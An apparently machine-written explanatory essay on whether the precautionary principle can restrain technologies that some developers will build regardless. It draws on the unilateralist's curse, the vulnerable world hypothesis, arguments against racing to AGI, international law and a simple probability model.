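# Can the precautionary principle govern technologies that some developers will build regardless?

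## The precautionary principle and developers who go ahead anyway

The precautionary principle is the rule that a serious threat may justify protective measures before the harm is scientifically certain. It grew out of German environmental policy in the 1970s, and governments have since written it into European Union law and many international agreements. It works best on activities that a government can forbid. But a person, company or state can develop some technologies without others' consent, and then everyone else's caution may prevent nothing.

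Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe a hypothetical case in which any of the world's twenty most technologically advanced nations can cool the earth by emitting sulfate aerosols. These tiny airborne particles would mimic the effect of a volcanic eruption (Svoboda, Keller and colleagues, 2011, *Sulfate Aerosol Geoengineering*). Each nation considers the step separately, and nineteen decide against it. One thinks the benefits outweigh the costs and starts its programme, and the planet's average temperature falls by almost one degree.

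Even if all twenty meant well and thought hard about the risks, the outcome depends on the most favourable of their twenty estimates. Bostrom and his co-authors call this bias towards action the unilateralist's curse. The temperature would have fallen even if the other nineteen had adopted the precautionary principle in its strictest form.

### Origins and wording

The German word *Vorsorge* means foresight, or provision for the future. O'Riordan's *The precaution principle in environmental management* dates the word's entry into West German public debate to the early 1970s, when a coalition of Social Democrats and Free Democrats was drawing up an environmental programme. The interior minister argued that policy should prevent damage by planning ahead instead of reacting after it occurred. The government made this a principle in its 1976 environmental report, which said that policy had to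 do more than ward off dangers and repair damage. It also required that "natural resources are protected and demands on them are made with care", in the translation printed in the Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *The Precautionary Principle* (1998).

German law separates precaution from the older duty of danger prevention, which requires the authorities to prevent damage that is foreseeable with reasonable probability. Precaution lets them act earlier, on plausible or serious indications of a risk. The Umweltbundesamt, Germany's environment agency, stresses in *Precautionary principle* that this gives the state legal power to act under uncertainty, with responses that range from gathering information to banning a substance. So in Germany, where the principle originated, it gave power, among other things, to a government that already had the means to use it.

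The idea spread from Germany to North Sea diplomacy, where ministers agreed in 1984 that coastal states "must not wait for proof of harmful effects before taking action". Its best-known form is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), in which governments declared that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty ..." to postpone cost-effective measures. Ministers from Europe and North America had adopted almost the same sentence at Bergen in 1990, without the words "cost-effective".

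A bolder version followed in January 1998, when the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN) convened thirty-two treaty negotiators, activists, scholars and scientists from the United States, Canada and Europe at Wingspread, the headquarters of the Johnson Foundation. In their statement, published in SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), they asked for precautionary measures against any threat of harm to health or the environment, dropping Rio's condition that the damage be serious or irreversible. They also said that "the proponent of an activity, rather than the public" should carry the burden of proof.

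Suppose a company wants to sell a new solvent, and a few animal studies hint that it damages the liver. Under the weak version of the principle, as in the Rio Declaration, a regulator cannot refuse to act merely because the link is unproven. It may still decide that a warning label is enough, or that the evidence is too thin to justify doing anything. Under the strong version, the solvent stays off the market until the company shows that it is safe. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes this burden as meeting some threshold of evidence, which need not be proof beyond all doubt. Most of the argument is then about where to set the threshold.

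The precautionary principle has many versions, and Sunstein (2002), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, borrows a scale of four from the lawyer Richard Stewart. Under the weakest, uncertainty does not preclude regulation. The second adds a margin of safety, limiting an activity to below the level at which harm has been found or predicted. The third requires the best available technology unless the activity's proponent can show that it poses no appreciable risk, and the fourth prohibits the activity unless the proponent can show this. Sunstein accepts the weak versions as a truism worth repeating but rejects the strong ones because every option carries risks, including doing nothing.

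The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) was meant to help officials apply the principle. The Commission wanted them to start with as complete a scientific evaluation as possible, then adopt measures in proportion to the chosen level of protection and review them as the science improved. It approved of how European law already handled the burden of proof for drugs, pesticides and food additives, which were "deemed hazardous until proven otherwise". But it declined to make this a general rule and left officials to decide case by case.

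A stricter version of the principle does not help the nineteen nations. The weak version, which says that uncertainty is no excuse for inaction, can guide anyone, even a government acting alone. The strong version is a prohibition, so it depends more heavily on an authority with the power to impose it, and that authority may not exist.

### The missing part

Philosophers who have tried to state the principle exactly tend to divide it into three parts. Alan Randall's formula, as set out in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls for a sufficiently potent remedy when a threat and the strength of the evidence for it both pass some level. Daniel Steel's "tripod" consists of a harm condition, a knowledge condition and a recommended precaution, which decision-makers adjust to one another in each case.

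Per Sandin identified four dimensions of the precautionary principle, which *A Precautionary Tale* (Santillo, 2000) lists as threat, uncertainty, action and command. In Sandin's scheme, command means only that action is mandatory, not just allowed. It leaves open who must obey and who will enforce the obligation, so it may not be what the nineteen nations lack. *Formalizing the Precautionary Principle* (Hausken, 2018) restates the four dimensions to account for players who respond to one another, which is closer to the difficulty here.

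To govern a technology that others can build regardless, the precautionary principle also needs an authority able to impose the remedy. Most versions of the principle leave this out. Lauren Hartzell-Nichols's framework for catastrophic threats comes closer than most because it asks decision-makers to identify the particular actors responsible for taking precautions, but it doesn't provide a way to compel those actors.

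The omission does little harm in the cases for which officials designed the principle. With a pesticide, for example, the threat is illness among people who eat the crop, the evidence is a set of toxicity studies, and the remedy is to refuse a licence. The authority is a regulator, and nobody names it because everyone knows which one it is. The Commission explained that if the company's studies leave too much doubt, the law does not entitle the authorities to permit the product except for test purposes. Reversing the burden of proof works here because the regulator can keep the product off the market simply by withholding approval until the company meets that burden.

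With the aerosols, the default is reversed. The twentieth nation needs no signature, and its programme goes ahead if the other nineteen do nothing. They may insist that it bears the burden of proof, but it doesn't have to present proof to anyone and faces no consequence if it doesn't.

The Commission called the choice of an acceptable risk "eminently political", to be settled by reference to the society that has to live with the risk. It was writing for a community with legislators and courts. The governments at Rio had no such institutions above them, and addressed Principle 15 to states "according to their capabilities". Elsewhere in the Declaration they affirmed each state's sovereign right to exploit its own resources, together with a responsibility not to damage the environment of others. They also agreed that a state planning something with serious cross-border effects should notify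 those affected and consult them early and in good faith. The twentieth nation would therefore owe its neighbours notice and consultation, but nothing in the text gives them a veto.

National law does not solve this problem either. Bostrom and colleagues point out that if every developer defers to the law of its own country, the problem reappears among countries, because the country with the most favorable view of the project is the most likely to permit it.

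States sometimes hold each other to precaution without a common ruler. In the late 1980s Britain doubted that the science justified costly cuts in the nutrients and sewage reaching the North Sea, but it still committed $2.5 billion to sewage treatment and another $600 million to stop dumping sludge at sea. O'Riordan attributes this partly to "equivalence of burden", the expectation that each party to a shared resource does its part whatever it thinks of the evidence. He also attributes it to bargaining, since Britain hoped to gain leverage on other matters. Britain was one of eight states that had to keep dealing with one another, and it cared what the others thought. For global problems, O'Riordan believed that something stronger was necessary, "a form of sovereignty that is transnational and binding for all states", which does not exist.

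### Why a developer goes ahead

A unilateral developer is any person, company or state that can develop a technology without the consent of others. What might stop such a developer depends on why it goes ahead, and four reasons need to be distinguished.

A developer who goes ahead when others hold back may have made an honest mistake. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, imported a dozen or two European rabbits into Australia, reportedly remarking that a few of them "could do little harm". Many other people could have done the same and had not. The rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland. Austin seems to have had no wish to hurt anyone, and Bostrom and colleagues deliberately leave selfishness out of their model, in which every agent wants the common good but some misjudge it.

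The natural remedy for error is information. The developer can look at other people's data and ask why nineteen competent judges have reached the opposite conclusion. If the judges are the ones in error, exchanging evidence should change their minds. This does not always work, because people often still disagree after seeing all the evidence, and with some technologies the information itself is dangerous to share.

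Developers who go ahead for private gain call for a different remedy. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, observes in *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition* that people are inclined to take reckless risks when the rewards are concentrated and quick while the harms are distant, uncertain and spread over many others. Such a developer may fully understand the danger. The OECD gives the example of the oil company Exxon, which it says suppressed internal research on global warming for the sake of profit. More information would not have helped, since the company already had it. A change in incentives might help, such as liability for damage or a charge that makes the polluter pay, both of which the governments at Rio endorsed. Liability, however, requires a court with power over the developer, so the lack of authority remains a problem.

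A third kind of developer would prefer that nobody built the technology, but builds it because a rival might. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium fission could produce a chain reaction and an explosion of unprecedented power. He decided to tell no one. When war broke out he changed his mind because he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, and by confiding in colleagues he set off the British bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build the weapon, after he came to think he had overestimated the German threat.

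The remedy for someone in Rotblat's position is mutual assurance, which means having good reason to believe that the rival is holding back too. A promise alone is seldom enough, because a rival that was secretly building would promise the same, and in 1939 there was no prospect of inspecting German laboratories. Rotblat also had more than one reason for going ahead, since his fear rested partly on a mistaken estimate.

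The last case is a developer who will proceed unless others prevent it. Bostrom and colleagues imagine five nations that could each carry out a climate project. Four agree to hold a vote and abide by the result. The fifth also wants to vote, but plans to go ahead whatever the result. They ask whether the four should let it take part, since it would influence their decision without giving up any of its own freedom, and they suggest that excluding it might encourage nations to accept such votes. It might, if the fifth nation valued taking part. If it is determined to proceed, excluding it keeps the vote fair but does not stop the project. The others could then stop it only by denying it the means or physically halting the work.

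A frightened company and a determined one can look alike from outside, since both keep building while others pause and both may say they have no choice. The difference shows only when someone offers the frightened company an assurance it can check. A government that mistakes fear for determination may threaten a developer that would have accepted a treaty. If it makes the opposite mistake, it will still be negotiating while the developer finishes the work.

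### Ways of holding a developer back

Voluntary restraint means holding back from developing a technology without legal or physical compulsion. The nineteen nations are an example. Such restraint costs nothing to administer, and it can succeed where everyone able to develop the technology agrees about the danger. But each party decides for itself and can change its mind.

Coordination means that each party holds back on condition that the others do. That condition makes it useful to a frightened developer who would not stop alone. It also makes coordination fragile, because one defection, or a believable rumour of one, frees everyone else to go ahead.

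That is the reason for verification and enforcement. Verification is how parties check that others are keeping to an agreement. Enforcement is the use of penalties or preventive action against those who break or refuse a rule. Inspectors may find a secret laboratory, but closing it takes enforcement. The OECD draws on a model from the study of regulation in which any workable system of control has to set a goal, gather information on whether people are meeting it, and change their behaviour if they are not. Voluntary restraint sets a goal but relies on conscience for the rest. An agreement with inspectors but no penalties also gathers information, which may be enough for parties who wanted to comply all along. A determined developer will probably not sign any agreement, so to deal with such developers, enforcement has to cover those who refuse a rule as well as those who break one.

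Containment limits people's capability rather than their conduct, by keeping the materials, knowledge or products needed for a technology from spreading, so that fewer people can go ahead, whatever their reasons. It is most promising early, while few people have the capability, but it can fail because of someone nobody thought was capable. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb, and each chose to keep it secret. Then the staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, who thought nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War, pieced the mechanism together and published it.

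## Philosophical and legal arguments about restraint that others do not share

If a careful company decides against building a dangerous product, a careless one may build it instead. The careful company has taken a precaution in the everyday sense, but the public may be worse off. This problem is a special case of a broader complaint about the precautionary principle.

### Risks on every side

Sunstein calls the strong version of the precautionary principle paralysing. He argues that it gives no direction at all, because every option carries risks. A nuclear reactor might leak, so the strong principle forbids building one. But a country without reactors may burn more coal and warm the climate, so the principle also forbids going without them.

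People still find it helpful, he thinks, because they look at only some of the risks. They dislike losses more than they like equal gains, so they give more weight to the harm a new drug might do than to the illness it might cure. They also overlook a restriction's effects elsewhere, a habit he calls system neglect. A rival's response is easy to overlook in this way. Suppose the directors of a laboratory compare a world with their new gene-editing tool to one without it, and prefer the second. If another laboratory is six months behind, they can choose only whether the tool appears now, in their hands, or in six months, in someone else's. If the other laboratory is careless, the strong principle forbids both building the tool and abstaining.

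In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), Stephen Gardiner responds by limiting the principle to catastrophic cases. For these he recommends the maximin rule, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Following John Rawls, he applies the rule only when decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and could face unacceptable outcomes under the other options. He adds that the threats must be realistic. Under these conditions the paralysis disappears, because only one option has a tolerable worst case.

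Critics object that few real disputes meet all of Gardiner's conditions. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) goes further by denying that precaution has a single core. It argues that several safety practices in navigation fit our intuitions better than a single core does, and that these practices cannot be ranked from weak to strong.

Gardiner's rule applies to the directors only if holding back guarantees them a tolerable outcome. If the rival's tool could cause the same catastrophe as their own, the worst outcome of abstaining is as bad as the worst outcome of building, and maximin gives them no reason to prefer either. The two laboratories could guarantee a tolerable outcome if both abstained, so the rule can apply to a group of developers without applying to any one of them.

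Sunstein later accepted a limited principle of this kind. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) reports that in *Laws of Fear* (2005) he endorsed an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for potential disasters whose probability nobody can assign. The principle lets regulators demand a large margin of safety on less evidence than usual, provided they look for the cheapest way to achieve it.

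In *Emerging Technologies, Extreme Uncertainty, and the Principle of Rational Precautionary Reasoning*, the legal scholars Beyleveld and Brownsword discuss regulators who know only that the probability of harm lies somewhere between zero and one. They argue that it is rational for these regulators to restrict a technology if the feared harm would be worse than losing the benefit, and if they believe the restriction will or might prevent the harm. A government worried about nanoparticles in tennis balls can usually believe this, since it can remove the balls from sale. A developer's directors may not be able to believe that their own abstention would prevent the harm if others will build the technology regardless.

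Daniel Steel, who proposed the "tripod", offers a test that suits their position better. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), he requires precautions to be proportional, meaning consistent and efficient. A precaution is inconsistent if the same version of the principle, with the same thresholds of harm and evidence, would also recommend against it. Among consistent precautions, efficiency favours the less costly.

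Suppose the directors count any catastrophe for which scientists can describe a plausible mechanism. Abstaining fails the test of consistency if a careless laboratory really is six months behind, because abstaining could then lead to catastrophe by a plausible route, but it passes if the laboratory is only a rumour. Under Steel's test, developers who point to a rival must therefore support that claim with evidence as good as they would accept for the danger itself. Other precautions, such as building a safer version or approaching the rival, may pass even where abstaining fails.

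### The dispute over relinquishment

In *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000), Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, made a bold case for relinquishment, which meant giving up whole lines of technology and even the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He feared genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics more than nuclear weapons because their products might copy themselves, and because people might eventually be able to misuse them with knowledge alone, without rare materials or large factories. The American decision to give up biological weapons encouraged him. He did not think good intentions would be enough, so he called for verification and a code of conduct under which scientists would refuse dangerous work.

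The inventor Ray Kurzweil replied that relinquishment on this scale would require something like a totalitarian state and would drive the work underground, where the least scrupulous people would continue it. He accepted narrower limits, such as a ban on machines that can reproduce themselves in the natural environment. The philosopher Max More objected in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000) that some people would carry on regardless, and that giving up the technologies would sacrifice the lives they might save. He later proposed a "proactionary principle", which calls for weighing the losses from restricting a technology alongside the dangers of allowing it.

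Joy feared these technologies partly because they are cheap and don't require rare materials. His critics were right that the same features make a ban hard to verify, which weakens his case. Kurzweil's narrow ban would have to stop the same underground laboratories, but it would require everyone else to give up less.

Treder (2003), in *Applying the Precautionary Principle to Nanotechnology*, tried to keep the principle while dropping abstention. He wrote for the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which he had founded with Chris Phoenix, about molecular manufacturing, the idea of using tiny machines to build products molecule by molecule. One widely publicised fear was "gray goo", small machines that feed on living matter and multiply out of control. Scientists did not then know whether this was possible.

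Treder distinguishes a strict form of the precautionary principle, which requires inaction whenever action might pose a risk, from an active form, which requires people to look for the least risky course and take responsibility for it. He reads Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration as an example of the active form. The strict form would forbid research that might lead to gray goo, but Treder rejects it because inaction is also dangerous. If responsible people do nothing, they may leave the technology to less responsible people, and the world will then understand too little about it to cope with misuse. A permanent global ban seemed unworkable to him because the same techniques were useful in medicine and electronics, and no military power would risk letting another develop the technology first.

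The center concluded that the safest course was a single development programme, whose products people everywhere could use under restrictions. This is hard to reconcile with Treder's reasons for rejecting a ban. If a government refuses to give up molecular manufacturing because a rival might develop it, that government is very unlikely to leave all development to someone else's programme. A single programme requires everyone outside it to abstain, so it would need nearly as much enforcement as a ban.

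Active precaution also gives every developer a reason to go ahead. Few people consider themselves irresponsible, so several competing laboratories may each conclude that the least risky course is to finish first themselves. Treder's distinction improves on the strict principle when a decision-maker can compare all the options impartially. Competing developers will struggle to do this because the comparison depends on how much each trusts itself.

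### The vulnerable world

How much one developer's caution achieves may depend on the technology. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and many have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He hypothesises that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from committing crimes, no institution can reliably make states cooperate, and people have a wide variety of motives. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of humanity or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a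 decade.

Bostrom claims only that nobody should be confident that the hypothesis is false. He describes four ways a world could be vulnerable.

In Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario, anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Even if nearly everyone refuses, a few people will want to destroy a city out of hatred or delusion, or just to see what happens. One actor's added caution does almost nothing to reduce this danger. Bostrom estimates that even halving the number of potential destroyers would reduce it by only about 5 or 10 per cent. He doesn't know whether devastation would take one such person or many thousands, so he spreads his uncertainty evenly over several orders of magnitude, and halving the number reduces it by only about three tenths of one order of magnitude.

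In a "safe first strike" scenario, a few powerful actors, typically states, have strong incentives to do enormous damage. Bostrom imagines a Cold War in which submarines were easy to track, so that whichever superpower struck first could destroy the other's missiles and escape retaliation. Caution on one side alone may not help much, because the other side still fears an attack and gains by striking first. But a change of attitude among a few governments could help a great deal, because the situation would be far less alarming between countries that regarded each other as Finland and Sweden do.

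In Bostrom's "worse global warming" scenario, millions of people each do a little damage that adds up to catastrophe, so one person's restraint achieves almost nothing. Bostrom suspects that a private gain of less than 1 per cent of annual income would tempt half the world's population to contribute.

Unilateral caution is most likely to work in the scenario Bostrom calls "surprising strangelets", after an imagined physics experiment that converts the planet into an exotic form of matter. The danger in this scenario is hidden, so even well-coordinated people would go ahead, believing the benefits outweighed the risk. Bostrom cites the 1954 Castle Bravo test as evidence that such dangers can be overlooked. American scientists expected the bomb to yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute to the reaction. A first developer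 that checks more carefully may find such an error in time, but this protects the world only if less careful developers do not then build the same technology.

Bostrom thinks relinquishing technological development in general looks hopeless, because it would require people almost everywhere to stop inventing things. If it succeeded, the permanent stagnation would itself be a catastrophe. He does favour giving up particular lines of work, such as using lasers to enrich uranium, which could make bomb material easier to produce in exchange for slightly cheaper nuclear power.

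More broadly, Bostrom recommends differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies relative to the ones that protect against them. This makes sense even if every possible technology will arrive eventually, because the order of arrival still matters. A vaccine platform built before an engineered virus appears can save people who would die if the platform came five years later. A single funder or researcher can contribute without anyone else's agreement, for example by working on disease surveillance instead of pathogens. Bostrom acknowledges that the policy cannot solve a vulnerability in which attack keeps its advantage over defence no matter how far technology advances. For a general solution, he turns to preventive policing and much stronger global governance.

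In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković argues that Bostrom dismisses relinquishment too quickly. Someone who knows nothing about a car's thousands of parts may think it impossible to repair, but a mechanic has a mental map of them and can find the faulty one. Ćirković wants researchers to build a similar map of possible technologies, so that societies could identify the catastrophic ones, which Bostrom calls "black balls", and avoid developing them. Such a map would make narrow relinquishment more practical, but it would also help anyone looking for a black ball, a danger the proposal needs to address.

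The economist Robin Hanson doubts that new technologies are becoming more dangerous. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2018 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he wrote that nobody had shown him data in which small groups grow more destructive over time. He cited Anders Sandberg, one of Bostrom's co-authors on the unilateralist's curse, who had found that an AK-47 rifle and a nuclear bomb have about the same theoretical lethality per dollar. Hanson also complained that Bostrom wrote almost nothing in his paper about the dangers of stronger government, and warned that extreme cases make bad policy.

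His point about data weakens any claim that the world has been growing steadily more vulnerable. It is less effective against Bostrom's hypothesis, because the discovery Bostrom describes may come without a preceding trend. The objection about government matters more for the precautionary principle, because it repeats Sunstein's objection at a larger scale. An authority strong enough to stop every determined developer would also be a serious risk, so precaution has to apply to that remedy too.

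In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) contrasts Bostrom's hypothesis with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that such ruinous capabilities are extremely unlikely to appear, even without stronger policing or global governance. He thinks many disputes about dangerous technology stem from which hypothesis people believe. He had long assumed the friendly version, and that societies should therefore pursue science aggressively and restrict only plainly harmful uses, but he came to doubt that this could hold forever.

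Nielsen objects to differential development on practical grounds. Safety is largely a public good, so markets supply too little of it, and Bostrom does not explain how to make protective work profitable. Someone who gives up a profitable but dangerous project for altruistic reasons leaves the profit to a competitor. Nielsen suggests taxing the harm, perhaps with an "AI danger tax" similar to a carbon tax. This would give self-interested developers a reason to reduce the harm, provided that a government could collect the tax from them. He also observes that warnings can backfire, since early alarms about AI seem to have inspired several ambitious people to found what became leading AI companies.

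### "If I don't, someone else will"

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the excuse in the title of his paper *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). One of his examples is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if nobody did the work, but reasons that another chemist would fill the post.

Glover distinguishes the claim that someone else will do the same thing anyway from the claim that one's own share is too small to matter. He answers the second by imagining a hundred armed bandits who descend on a village where a hundred people each have a bowl of a hundred beans. If each bandit takes one bowl, each leaves one villager hungry. If each instead takes one bean from every bowl, the villagers end up just as hungry, but no bandit has made a noticeable difference. Glover concludes that people must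 count their share of a combined harm even when that share is imperceptible. This reasoning applies well to worsening global warming.

The claim that someone else would do the work anyway is harder to dismiss. Glover, who judged acts largely by their consequences, conceded that this excuse is sometimes sound. But he thought people rely on it too readily because they ignore side effects. Refusing may encourage colleagues to refuse, while accepting makes the work look respectable. The replacement may also be less able or less keen. Later experiments have tested how readily people use the excuse. Its soundness depends on facts about the replacement that the person making it seldom checks.

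Some philosophers hold that the scientist would do wrong even if all those facts were favourable. In *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz discusses the Allied airmen who bombed Dresden in 1945. So many aircraft took part that the result would have been much the same without any one of them, yet he holds that people who knowingly join in a collective harm are responsible for it whatever difference they make. If he is right, the scientist's own responsibility is a good reason to refuse, but refusing for that reason does not make the weapon any less likely. A government deciding how to protect the public still has to know what refusal would change.

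One developer's restraint would often delay a technology, even if another developer would build it anyway. Suppose one company can finish a dangerous tool in 2030 and a second in 2032. If the first goes ahead, it is responsible for two extra years in which the tool exists, and for any harm done in them. If a defence will be ready in 2031, going ahead exposes people for a year, while holding back avoids that exposure entirely. If the defence is decades away, the delay is worth less, though people who live safely through it still benefit. A company that excuses itself by saying the tool would be built anyway is treating its release in 2030 as equal to its release in 2032.

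If the tool cures a disease, a two-year delay also harms the patients who die waiting for it, which is More's objection to relinquishment. The first company may also be more careful than the second. So the distinction between hastening a harm and causing it refutes the claim that abstaining never matters, without showing that abstaining is always right.

### Whether rivals would go ahead anyway

The excuse that another developer will build a technology anyway assumes that developer's decision is already fixed. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) question this assumption for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI at least as capable as the most competent humans in every cognitive field. They oppose the view that a state, usually the United States, should make speed its main aim so that it builds AGI before its competitors.

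The case for racing is most persuasive when the rival is a dictatorship. Supporters believe that AGI could give whoever controls it a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to dominate the world. If democracies abstained, an authoritarian government might use that advantage to make its rule permanent and worldwide. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run the leading AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic, have both argued that democracies need to develop AGI first. In 2024 a commission advising the US Congress on China recommended an AGI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. Supporters add that AGI could cure diseases, and that researchers can learn to make powerful AI safe only by working on it.

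Bostrom describes how the fear that a rival will not wait could lead people to accept even an extreme danger. In his example, the leaders of the Manhattan Project calculate a 1 per cent chance that a nuclear explosion would set fire to the atmosphere, and they need ten years to settle the question. They would want humanity to wait, but they would also fear that Hitler would not, and might go ahead with the test.

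In reply, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum first accept most of this, then change the payoffs one step at a time. The table gives their illustrative payoffs for one of two competing states. The numbers show only that state's order of preference.

| Assumption added at each step | Both hold back | It races alone | It holds back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The view of those who favour racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
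| A race is more dangerous than they admit | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Winning brings less power than they expect | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Cooperation brings benefits of its own | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The top row shows a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing, whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither raced. In the second row, a mutual race is worth less because haste leaves less time for safety. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study AI at each level of ability before something stronger replaces it. Even if researchers solved the technical problem of making AI do as its designers intend, other dangers would remain, such as deliberate misuse or a preventive war by the losing side.

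In the third row, the gain from winning is smaller because a small lead may not bring domination, and a competitor could steal the leading system or sabotage the work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing is then no longer the dominant strategy. With these numbers, though, racing is still the better choice if the other state races and no worse if it doesn't.

Their case therefore depends heavily on the bottom row, where holding back together becomes the best outcome. Each state should now do whatever it expects the other to do. If the numbers are taken literally, a state does better by holding back whenever the chance that the other will also hold back is above one in three. But the value of 5 assumes that states can cooperate effectively, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum want verification and strong enforcement to make that likely. They do not try to estimate whether states will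 agree to either.

In the bottom row, expectations matter so much that a state can cause a race by speeding up to win one. Its competitor then has reason to think that restraint is hopeless, and the competitor's response seems to confirm the first state's fear. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that no race to AGI was yet under way. Governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced AI, talent still moved between countries, and companies were publishing many of their strongest models. They also cited Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had found no good public evidence that China was pursuing such a race. These conditions could change quickly, so the argument about expectations is more durable than this evidence.

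Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument for restraint applies to frightened developers, whose plans depend on what they think others will do. They take no position on whether a state should race against a rival that is certain to race, because they consider that certainty unrealistic. In their table, holding back against such a rival has a payoff of 0 and racing has a payoff of 1, though they add that the danger of human extinction might reverse the order. Their argument is therefore a good answer to people who merely assume that a rival will race regardless, but it offers nothing to people who actually face one.

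Deterrence is one possible answer. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss a proposal by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues in which states threaten to sabotage any project that comes close to AI far beyond human ability. They think this might delay such AI but doubt that deterrence could last, since better algorithms and chips would eventually let developers work without large, visible data centres. If defences against hacking improved, the threat might also come to depend on missiles, with a risk of nuclear war.

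### A legal duty to seek regulation

Druzin and colleagues argue that under international law, the precautionary principle already requires states to regulate AI that might threaten human survival, and to cooperate in doing so.

Druzin and colleagues argue that precaution has become a general principle of international law that reaches beyond the environment. Treaties on chemicals, biotechnology and food safety contain versions of it. In 2011 the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea connected precaution with due diligence, the duty of states to take appropriate care over activities they sponsor, even where the evidence of danger is incomplete. In an earlier dispute over a nuclear fuel plant, the tribunal told Ireland and Britain that "prudence and caution" required them to exchange information about risks and find ways to deal with them. Druzin and colleagues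 infer a similar duty to cooperate over AI.

Druzin and colleagues also argue that human rights rulings, taken together, oblige a state to control AI developers within its borders for the sake of people everywhere. The right to life requires governments to protect people as well as refrain from killing them, and the UN Human Rights Committee has said that this covers reasonably foreseeable threats. In a case against Australia, it considered dangers that rising seas could pose in ten to fifteen years. The European Court of Human Rights expects governments to license and supervise dangerous activities. The Inter-American Court has held that states can be responsible for serious environmental damage abroad that originates on their territory.

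Opponents such as the legal scholar John McGinnis say that regulators should wait until they know more, since the benefits of AI are certain and the existential danger is not. Druzin and colleagues answer by quoting Vanuatu's ambassador, who said of conclusive proof during the 1991 climate negotiations, "The proof, we fear, will kill us."

The precautionary principle's status in international law is unsettled. A World Trade Organization panel noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as a principle of general international law. In 2010 the International Court of Justice declined to read a precautionary approach as reversing the burden of proof in a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay. On a weaker reading, precaution only permits states to act. That still has some use, because a government could restrict a dangerous AI product and cite precaution in its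 defence if a trading partner complained.

A duty of the stronger kind would be most useful for restraining companies. Human rights law does not bind them directly, but the duty would require the state where they work to supervise them, and that state has courts and police to do it with. If a company moved to a more permissive country, the government there would have the same duty, at least on paper.

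Nobody has comparable power over governments. Druzin and colleagues accept that it may be hard to find a tribunal with jurisdiction over precaution in general, which is one reason they turn to human rights bodies. These bodies have limited reach over the most important states. The United States has not accepted the Human Rights Committee's power to hear individual complaints, and China has signed but not ratified the treaty the committee oversees. Druzin and colleagues reply that the right to life is also customary law and so binds every state, but a state can be bound by a rule that no court can apply to it.

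The duty is also vague. Human rights bodies let governments choose their own means of protecting life, and Druzin and colleagues leave open what form AI regulation should take. A government could pass a modest safety law, attend international talks and say it had done what the law required, while its companies continued much as before. The duty gives states that already want an agreement a common standard and an argument to use at home. A state determined to go ahead would be breaking the law, but other states would still have to decide how to respond.

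## Mathematical models of unilateral action and technology races

In the aerosol example, one nation in twenty judged the project worthwhile, and that was enough for it to go ahead. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how often this will happen when a project is harmful. In their model, nobody gains by going first. Models of technology races add an incentive to go first, and they differ on whether the risk of a disaster that would strike every competitor is enough to make the competitors slow down.

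### How the unilateralist's curse arises

Suppose N agents can each carry out a project whose true value to the world is V. No agent knows V, so each makes an estimate equal to V plus a random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. The errors are independent and average zero, so no agent is systematically optimistic.

Write F(x) for the probability that an agent's error is no greater than x. An agent holds back if its error is no greater than −V, which has probability F(−V). All N agents hold back with probability F(−V)^N, so the probability that at least one goes ahead is

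1 − F(−V)^N

Suppose the project is harmful, with V = −1, and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A single agent wrongly goes ahead 15.9 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one agent does so is 49.9 per cent with four agents, 57.8 per cent with five, 82.2 per cent with ten, and 96.8 per cent with the twenty in the aerosol example. Each agent is as careful as before, but there are more chances for one of them to make a large enough mistake.

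Similarly, when many people bid at an auction for an object of uncertain value, the winner tends to be someone who overestimated it, which economists call the winner's curse. The highest estimate decides the outcome, and it rises further above the true value as the group grows. Averaging the estimates instead should in principle make a larger group more accurate, because independent errors cancel out.

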